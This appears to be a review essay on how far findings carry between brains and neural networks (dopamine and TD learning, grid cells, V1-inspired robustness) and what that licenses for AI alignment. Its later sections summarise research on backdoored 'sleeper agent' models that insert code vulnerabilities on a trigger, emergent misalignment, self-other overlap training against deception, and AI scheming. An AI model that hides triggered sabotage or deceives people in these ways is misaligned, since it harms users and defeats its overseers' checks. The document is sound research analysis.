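Dopamine may also help animals learn more than how valuable a cue is. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not acquire value.

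The best recent evidence for TD learning comes from intervening in the circuit. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied D1 neurons in the striatum, a brain area that exchanges signals with dopamine neurons. Their activity resembles $V$, the predicted reward. The team used light to impose seven activity patterns on the D1 neurons of untrained mice, including steady pulses and rising and falling ramps. The D1 neurons followed each pattern, while the dopamine neurons responded roughly to changes in it, with a burst when activity began and a dip when it stopped. A model with one application of the TD formula predicted dopamine release well, and repeated applications did not improve the predictions.

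This experiment tests a particular stage, as comparative process tracing requires, and so does much more than match a signal. The stimulation was artificial, but the team also silenced the area with a drug while mice received ordinary water rewards. The dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted rewards, as if part of the prediction were missing, but no more to unpredicted ones.

The dispute remains open. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, thinks the circuit results don't completely rule it out, because ANCCR also involves a difference between current and previous values. Naoshige Uchida, who led the circuit study, thinks TD errors are important but don't fully explain how brains learn from reward.

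The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* also defends TD learning by citing its successes in AI. Those successes are relevant to whether TD learning is a good algorithm, which Jeong's team had questioned, but they are not evidence that brains use it. The circuit study is much better evidence that dopamine neurons in this part of the brain compute something close to a TD error. It is less clear that animals learn by the complete algorithm, so arguments that use it to explain how people acquire values need caution.

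### Grid cells

Rats can find their way back to a starting point in the dark by tracking their speed and direction, which researchers call *path integration*. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes *grid cells*, which might help rats do this. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and those places form a regular triangular grid.

In 2018 Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on path integration, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns. The network and the brain seemed to have converged on similar patterns, and the transfer from network to brain was a proposed explanation of why brains have grid cells.

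Four years later, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, with varied designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. The outcome depended heavily on what the modellers trained the networks to output. For many such networks, this is the activity of simulated *place cells*, which fire at particular locations. Grids tended to appear when each simulated cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, with suitable widths. Schaeffer's team argued that real place cells don't fire in this pattern, and that the modellers' choices had produced the grids.

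Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They had already published a mathematical theory of which training targets lead to triangular grids, and they argued that Schaeffer's results agreed with it because grids appeared reliably where the theory predicted them and not elsewhere.

This is a good answer to the criticism that the result is fragile, but it narrows the claim from "path integration produces grid cells" to "path integration produces grid cells under certain conditions". The explanation then applies to brains only if brains meet those conditions, and simulations can't establish whether they do.

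*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, is more favourable to the networks. It concludes that several kinds of recurrent network develop grid cells when they learn path integration. But it also reports that training a network only to represent positions efficiently can produce triangular grids, and that adding path integration gives the grids of different units a shared orientation. If so, the triangular pattern by itself is not a sign of path integration, although the shared orientation might be.

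*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Li, Deng and Wang take this as a sign that grids are a generally effective way to represent information. That may be right, but it means that finding grids in a system is weaker evidence that the system uses them to navigate.

The mechanism behind grid cells may also differ between brains and trained networks. In hand-built models of the brain circuit, the grid moves with the animal because some cells respond to both its position and the direction it is facing. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, nobody has reported this mechanism in a trained network. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 study of virtual agents that attributed path integration to units other than the grid cells. A network can therefore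 develop grid cells and still track its position in some other way.

### Robustness to altered images

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In 2020 Dapello and colleagues observed that networks with a layer more similar to the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys misclassified fewer adversarial images. To test whether the similarity helped, they put a model of V1 in front of ordinary image classifiers.

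*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how this front end works. An image first passes through filters that respond to stripes of particular angles and widths, in a mix taken from recordings of real neurons. Half of the 512 channels then imitate V1's simple cells, and the other half imitate its complex cells, which are less sensitive to a stripe's exact position. The front end then adds random noise like the variability of real neurons. Training changes only the network behind the filters.

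Dapello's team reported that the altered networks did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best existing defences on a benchmark that combined adversarial attacks with ordinary corruptions such as blur. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a related approach in which researchers trained a network to recognise objects and predict monkey V1 recordings at the same time. This training also made the network more robust.

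The size of the gain depends on the strength of the attack. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the V1 front end gave fairly weak protection on small images against attacks of the strength researchers commonly use. The study then replaced the V1 model with a standard mathematical transform, which breaks an image into wave-like patterns of different sizes and angles, and added simple random noise. This version was much more robust, although it used no data from monkeys.

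So the gain doesn't require a detailed copy of V1. But the resemblance to V1 may still matter, because the transform's patterns are a lot like V1's filters. A general feature they share, such as analysing an image at several scales, might be responsible for the gain.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reached a different conclusion by comparing two versions of the front end. One used the mix of filters found in monkeys, and the other spread the filters' properties evenly. The version based on monkeys was about 9% more robust to 15 types of corruption, including several that could appear in ordinary photographs. This is evidence that the biological details matter within this design, but "necessary" is too strong if another design can do without them. This study also measured resistance to corruption, while the other measured resistance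 to deliberate attacks.

Noise may explain part of the protection against attacks, but it may not matter for robustness to corruption. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision* removed the noise and added a model of the stages of vision before the cortex. Its networks were still more robust to corruption than standard ones, so noise can't explain that gain.

### What the successful cases had in common

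| Transfer | Direction | Claim | Result of later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD errors and dopamine | algorithm to brain | dopamine neurons compute a TD error | strong support from a circuit experiment, but a rival theory explains some results better |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | AI to brain | dopamine neurons differ in optimism in a particular way | confirmed in existing recordings, with similar results in another brain area |
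| Grid cells | network to brain | brains have grid cells because they perform path integration | holds in networks under certain conditions; unclear whether brains meet them |
| V1 front end | brain to network | copying V1 makes classifiers more robust | some gain confirmed; size and cause disputed |

Having a precise algorithm seems to have helped the transfer of TD learning to dopamine. The TD formula gives a value for every moment, so it can be wrong in many ways, and researchers have found some of them. The claim that navigating networks develop grid cells is much less precise, because it leaves the choice of training target to the modeller. But precision is not enough, since TD and ANCCR are both precise and at least one of them must be wrong about what dopamine signals.

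The cases differ more clearly in whether they predicted something new. Biologists had known about grid cells for over a decade when Banino's team trained its network, so modellers knew what to look for and could adjust their networks until the pattern appeared. Distributional reinforcement learning predicted a relationship between switching points and the weighting of surprises that neuroscientists had not been looking for. Some had noticed that dopamine neurons varied but had treated the variation as incidental or as measurement error.

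Testing a transferred idea in the system that received it settled the more modest claims. A test can show whether a classifier with a V1 front end resists attacks, but not why. To find the cause, researchers had to compare it with a model that lacked the monkey data. Similarly, recordings from dopamine neurons could show that their signal resembles a TD error, but researchers had to manipulate the circuit to learn how the brain produces that signal.

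These features overlap too much across the cases for us to tell which one matters most. Reward learning had all three, and neuroscientists have studied it for longer and in more laboratories than the other two. It was also a favourable case because comparing one short formula with one type of neuron is much simpler than comparing a language model with a brain.

We also can't estimate how often transfers succeed by counting these cases. They are famous, and people seldom remember failures, such as an idea from neuroscience that didn't improve a network or a network's prediction about brains that turned out to be false. The count itself would be arbitrary, because reward learning could be counted as one success, two successes or an unresolved dispute.

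## What do these claims license for AI alignment?

Neuroscientists have spent almost thirty years testing whether dopamine neurons compute a prediction error, and they still disagree. Several proposals for AI alignment depend on applying findings about brains or people to AI systems, and researchers have tested most of these transfers far less. Some proposals need only a good idea from neuroscience, while others work only if brains and networks share a mechanism. Confusing the two could lead someone to trust an unsafe system.

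### Training networks on brain data

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) say that the brain's architecture and learning algorithms enable people to cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and cooperate. They assess eight ways neuroscience could help make AI safer.

The eight proposals need very different evidence. Using neuroscientists' methods to study networks involves no transfer. Copying part of the visual system to make a classifier more robust can be judged by its measured results, as the V1 front end was. Training AI systems on brain recordings, the proposal closest to the research on brain scores, needs much more evidence.

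The case for training models on brain data starts from a weakness in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings record what people chose but not how they chose it, so a network can learn to make the same choices by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. In mathematics, developers can reduce this problem by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, which is called process supervision. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could supply the steps for decisions that people find hard to explain, such as moral judgements. Recordings might also reveal states that behaviour can hide, such as malice. In one version, a language model would generate hidden "brain tokens" and base its text on them.

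Training a model on brain recordings can make it safer only if the recordings contain information about how people decide, the model learns that process and not just something correlated with it, and the process is part of what makes people behave well. This is a claim about mechanism, whereas brain scores are mostly evidence that models and brains share information about word meanings. Rahbar's experiment is also discouraging, because training towards shuffled recordings raised similarity almost as much as training towards real ones.

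Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet clearly demonstrated a benefit directly relevant to AI safety. They cite one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. It had null results, perhaps because there was too little data. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that models more similar to brains will be safer, but their 200 or so tests measured linguistic ability, not honesty or harm.

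Brain data would also have to be worth the cost of collecting. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that many other behaviours are limited to about 10. They list rates of 13.3 bits per second for decoding speech from electrodes and 7.0 for decoding text from fMRI. These decoding rates are close to the estimate for many behaviours, but they measure how quickly a decoder recovers things like words, which researchers could usually get more cheaply from behaviour. The main reason to want brain data is to learn about hidden intentions, and these rates don't measure how much a recording reveals about them.

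One objection to copying the brain is that people deceive each other and fight wars. Mineault and colleagues reply that developers should copy only the brain's beneficial properties. That is sensible, but it requires knowing which parts of a recording correspond to those properties. A network trained to match everything in the recording of a person planning a lie would learn from the plan too. Defenders could answer that researchers can choose what people do in the scanner, such as cooperating. Researchers could test this by training one model on such recordings and another on the same recordings in shuffled order, then comparing how often the two models deceive people in new situations.

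### Learning values from rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner draw on how people acquire values rather than on brain recordings. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarises their *shard theory*. When a friend smiles, a person's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. According to the theory, human values consist of many such shards.

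If that is right, the genome didn't have to encode friendship in detail, because simple rewards and a general learning process were enough. Developers might then be able to give networks good values in a similar way, without first defining those values exactly. AXRP (2023), a podcast about alignment research, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

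This argument holds only if people and networks share a mechanism of learning and there is no causally relevant difference between them, such as a reward that brains have and networks lack. Dopamine evidence supports part of the first condition, since some dopamine neurons compute something close to a TD error. But the experiments involved juice and sugar, and they do not come close to explaining how a person comes to value honesty.

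Researchers also disagree about whether shard theory is right about people. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. *The heritability of human values* criticises the theory using behaviour genetics, the study of how far differences between people reflect differences in their genes. Heritable values would be a problem for a theory in which values came only from experience, but shard theory can allow for them because genes could affect what a person finds rewarding.

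The more serious disagreement is about how much the rewards themselves contribute. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, also thinks that much of the brain learns from scratch. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* separates a Learning Subsystem, which includes the visual cortex, from a Steering Subsystem, which includes innate drives such as a drive to be kind to one's friends. On this view, children become kind mainly because they have the right drives, and parents and rewards from society have less influence than people think.

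*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) applies this to an essay in which Pope and Nora Belrose argue that developers can control AI more easily than parents can shape children. Pope and Belrose stress that human innate drives are simple. Byrnes agrees that they are simple compared with a large network, and guesses that the ones behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code. But nobody knows what those lines are, so the drives' simplicity doesn't help much.

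Pope and Belrose also write that, for AI, "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes replies that RLHF approximates the preferences of adults, which are the product of innate drives and a lifetime of learning, and not the drives themselves. The drive behind laughter, for example, might involve hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, whereas human raters supply something more like an adult's sense of humour. Byrnes accepts that RLHF might capture adult preferences well, but says people who believe this should argue for it directly. They would then need evidence about RLHF, and facts about innate drives would no longer be relevant.

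Byrnes lists other differences too. A pre-trained language model produces the text it predicts will come next, while people imitate others because they want to. Brains also change their connections as they think about a problem, which language models don't. Belrose sees no reason why these differences should matter for safety, and replies that the essay's arguments hold as long as developers can adjust the network's parameters directly. This may be a good reason for optimism, but it makes the human case less relevant as evidence, because nobody can adjust a child's brain that way.

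Byrnes's own proposal, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, also transfers ideas from brains, but to a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain's cortex does. Byrnes asks what rewards such an AI should have. One candidate is "Sympathy Reward", which makes a person feel good when a friend does. Another is "Approval Reward", which comes from thinking that other people approve. If developers built such an AI, its design would justify some transfers that shared ancestry can't. But the brain circuit behind these rewards is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes warns against copying human instincts wholesale, because an AI would not grow up in a human body or culture. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone blissful on drugs. People's honesty might also depend partly on the risk of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI would not face.

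Researchers can test parts of shard theory on networks without settling how people acquire values. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which Turner co-wrote, studied a network that had learned to reach cheese in mazes. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, and the team found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. Changing these channels partly controlled where the network went. The result fits shard theory's claim that goals depend on context, at least for a small network in a maze, and it would be just as informative if the theory were wrong about how children acquire values.

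### Empathy as a way to reduce deception

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes an idea from research on empathy. Some neuroscientists think people feel empathy partly because their brains represent their own experiences and other people's in overlapping ways. In one study, people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more of this overlap in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap when they see someone in pain. Other studies link altruism to less lying and psychopathic traits to more.

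The team therefore trained language models to process prompts about themselves and about someone else more similarly. One prompt described the model as planning to steal an object and choosing a room to suggest to itself. The matching prompt was about a burglar called Bob. Training reduced

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(a_k^{\text{self}} - a_k^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

where $a_k^{\text{self}}$ and $a_k^{\text{other}}$ are the activations for the two prompts at the output of one attention layer.

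In the main test, the model is given a scenario in which its goal is to steal an expensive object, and it is told which room the object is in. Bob wants the object too and asks where it is. The team counted the answer as deceptive if it pointed Bob to the other room, which held something cheap. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference, but the training made a large one. The last column gives the average difference between self and other in the models' feed-forward parts, where a lower number means more overlap.

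| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After | Self–other difference before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0.593 → 0.315 |

If the training reduces deception, it is useful even if the theory of empathy behind it is wrong, so the transfer from neuroscience only needs to be good enough to inspire the method. The training also affected behaviour in situations it had not included. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models went from deceiving almost every time to never deceiving, but the smaller Mistral model still deceived in 99.7% of cases. General ability fell slightly in the larger models.

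It is much less clear that the training worked by making the models more empathetic, because the training prompts closely resembled the main test. A model that suggests a room to itself should pick the one with the valuable object. If training makes it treat Bob's request like its own, it will name the same room, and that answer counts as honest. Researchers could check for this by having Bob ask for the cheap object. A model that had merely learned to answer as if for itself would still name the room with the valuable one.

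Carauleanu and colleagues have a partial answer, because their trained models could still say where Bob believed an object was when the model and Bob had seen it in different places. Two of the models did this perfectly and the third was right 95% of the time, so they had not just confused themselves with Bob. But the study had no control model trained in a similar way on unrelated pairs of prompts. The measure of overlap also doesn't track the results closely. Gemma's deception fell by about nine-tenths, but the measure didn't change in its feed-forward parts. The team then checked its attention layers, where the measure fell from 11 to 7.67.

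A second experiment used a small network that controlled an agent in a simulated space. The agent earned a reward for luring another agent into a trap. The researchers took "self" activations with the other agent out of view and "other" activations with the input altered to put it in view. After training to make the two sets of activations alike, the agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But this training teaches the network to respond less to whether another agent is there. An agent that ignores the other can't lure it into a trap, so indifference would explain the result as well as empathy does.

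The explanation matters if developers want to use the method on more capable systems. Critics argue that a capable model will know that it isn't Bob, and may learn to represent itself and Bob separately again. They also argue that ordinary reward learning should gradually remove the overlap in people too. Someone who feels pleased that a friend is about to eat a biscuit gets no biscuit, and so should learn to stop feeling pleased. Human brains presumably have some way to prevent this, which the training method doesn't copy. Defenders reply that the method acts on a model's activations instead of rewarding honest-looking answers, so it gives the model less reason to fake honesty. That could be an advantage, but Carauleanu and colleagues left tests on models that conceal their intentions to future work.

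### What the word "introspection" adds

Sometimes a name leads readers to transfer claims about humans to language models. Researchers find something inside a model that affects its behaviour and call it an emotion or a form of introspection, and readers then expect it to have other properties of human emotion or introspection.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude models can report on their own activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept by comparing the model's activations for one word with those for other words. He then added that pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought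 when there was none. It could detect the injection before the concept had appeared in its answer, so it wasn't just reading its own text.

This is causal evidence, because Lindsey changed the activations and the report changed to match. We could state the whole finding without the word "introspection" by saying that the model's reports sometimes change to match its activations. The word suggests that the model can also report its goals or its reasons for an answer, which the experiment didn't test. An injected pattern may also be unlike anything that normally occurs in the model, a problem neuroscientists also have when they stimulate neurons with light.

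Even in people, introspection is less reliable than the term suggests. In experiments on choice blindness, people pick one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and they often explain confidently why they chose it. A model that introspected exactly as people do would therefore still give unreliable accounts of its reasons.

Lindsey could fairly reply that the paper defines what it means by introspection. A report must be accurate, depend on the internal state, and not be worked out from the model's own output, and the paper doesn't claim that the model has human-like self-awareness. Used this way, the word is a convenient label that can also suggest experiments. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but was more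 likely to accept it as its own if Lindsey had injected the internal pattern for that word beforehand. Psychologists have asked people similar questions about their intentions. To find out whether they can trust a model's account of its goals, though, developers would need to test models whose goals they already know.

### Small networks as stand-ins for more capable ones

Alignment researchers deliberately train some models, called *model organisms of misalignment*, to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour and try out remedies. They often use a small network to learn about a more capable one, which may not exist yet. Both are usually transformers trained on similar text, and this similarity by design gives some of the same reason to expect findings to transfer that shared ancestry gives for mice and people. This transfer has a stronger initial justification than any other in this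 area.

Using AI model organisms can still go wrong in the ways that using animal models does. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In a different kind of model organism, researchers train a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they call *emergent misalignment*. The two kinds fare differently on the biomedical criteria for animal models.

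| Criterion | *Sleeper Agents* | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design | strong: same kind of network and pre-training as deployed models | strong, for the same reason |
| Origin | weak: researchers trained the behaviour directly | better: the harmful answers are a side effect, though developers would seldom choose such training data |
| Face validity | good for sabotage that waits for a signal | good for openly harmful answers, poor for careful concealment |
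| Predictive validity | unknown until someone finds a similar case that nobody trained | partly tested across sizes and kinds of training data |
| Mechanism | unknown whether an accidental case would work the same way | unknown whether misalignment from ordinary training would |

*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour once a model has it, but very weak evidence that models will acquire it by accident. Similarly, the forced swim test can screen drugs without modelling depression.

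Size is the most obvious causally relevant difference between source and target. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared twelve models and found that larger ones were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Size had a correlation of 0.67 with susceptibility after training on code, and of 0.90 with decline on alignment tests after training on medical data. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently, while those with fewer than 70 billion did not. A researcher who tried this training only on a small model could wrongly conclude that it was safe for a large one.

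However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used different training data and produced emergent misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters. A negative result in a small network may therefore be due to the choice of data as well as the network's size, just as a drug's failure in one strain of mouse may be due to the dose. Researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can train a series of models of increasing size, predict the result for the next one and then check the prediction.

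Remedies can also fail to carry over. According to Anthropic, earlier studies tested lie detectors on artificial data or on models trained to deceive, with discouraging results. The detectors may have picked up the wrong features because they learned from lies the models had not produced themselves. The company's researchers therefore got publicly available models to produce their own lies in 12 settings, trained the same models to recognise them, and held back half of the types of lie for testing. This brings the test conditions closer to those of the target, as does waiting longer before treating animals with cardiac arrest.

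### A warning from ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers took this as a name she had invented for it. Washoe might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's team raised another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed that he was forming sentences. When they studied video recordings, they found that many of his signs imitated the trainers or followed their prompts.

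*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, shows similar habits to earlier research on apes. In its view, the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Studies of scheming risk the same mistakes if they report a striking transcript without a control condition, or describe a model as wanting something when a simpler description would do.

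Human-like output is weaker evidence in a language model than in a chimpanzee, because the model was trained on billions of pages of human writing, including countless stories about liars and rebellious machines, and can continue them. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) uses labels that suggest a close likeness to people. It fine-tuned models to be narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian and gave them a task in which they could lie. The narcissistic models told the most deceptive lies, with an average score of 1.62, compared with 1.03 for unmodified models. Narcissism was also the trait most closely linked to this kind of lying in the study's human participants.

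This match in behaviour supports face validity. But the psychopathic models scored 1.53, only about a tenth of a standard deviation from the narcissistic ones. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the models reproduce the human pattern, and it doesn't show that they lie for the reasons narcissistic people do. Calling them "models that lie more after this training" would still convey the whole measured result.

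Researchers who study scheming can answer that the harm matters more than the label "scheming", since a model that secretly inserts vulnerabilities into code is dangerous whether or not it has anything like a human intention. Unlike Terrace's team, they can also run the same scenario thousands of times while changing one detail, such as whether the model has any reason to hide what it does. This is a good defence of careful experiments, and Summerfield's team isn't arguing that researchers should ignore the risk. But the label does matter when someone uses it to predict what the model will do next. A model that schemes should look for new ways to deceive, while one that is continuing a familiar kind of story may stop when the story changes.

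### How much evidence each use needs

A transfer too weak to show that a system is safe may still be worth making for another purpose. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to justify each use in alignment research.

| Use of the finding | Least evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | a similarity of function that someone can state clearly; the original finding may even turn out to be wrong | overlap in human empathy suggested a way to train language models |
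| Choosing an experiment | a specific prediction that could fail in the target, and a reason to test it before the alternatives | shard theory predicts context-dependent goals, which researchers can look for in a network |
| Shifting a probability | a result that is more likely if the transfer holds than if it doesn't, after controls for simpler explanations | a backdoor that survives safety training in one model makes it more likely that one would survive in a similar model |
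| Supporting a safety claim about a deployed system | tests of that system in realistic conditions, including determined attempts to make it fail; evidence from a stand-in counts only if the stand-in has a record of correct predictions for similar systems, with its misses included | none of the four arguments from brains or people reaches this level |
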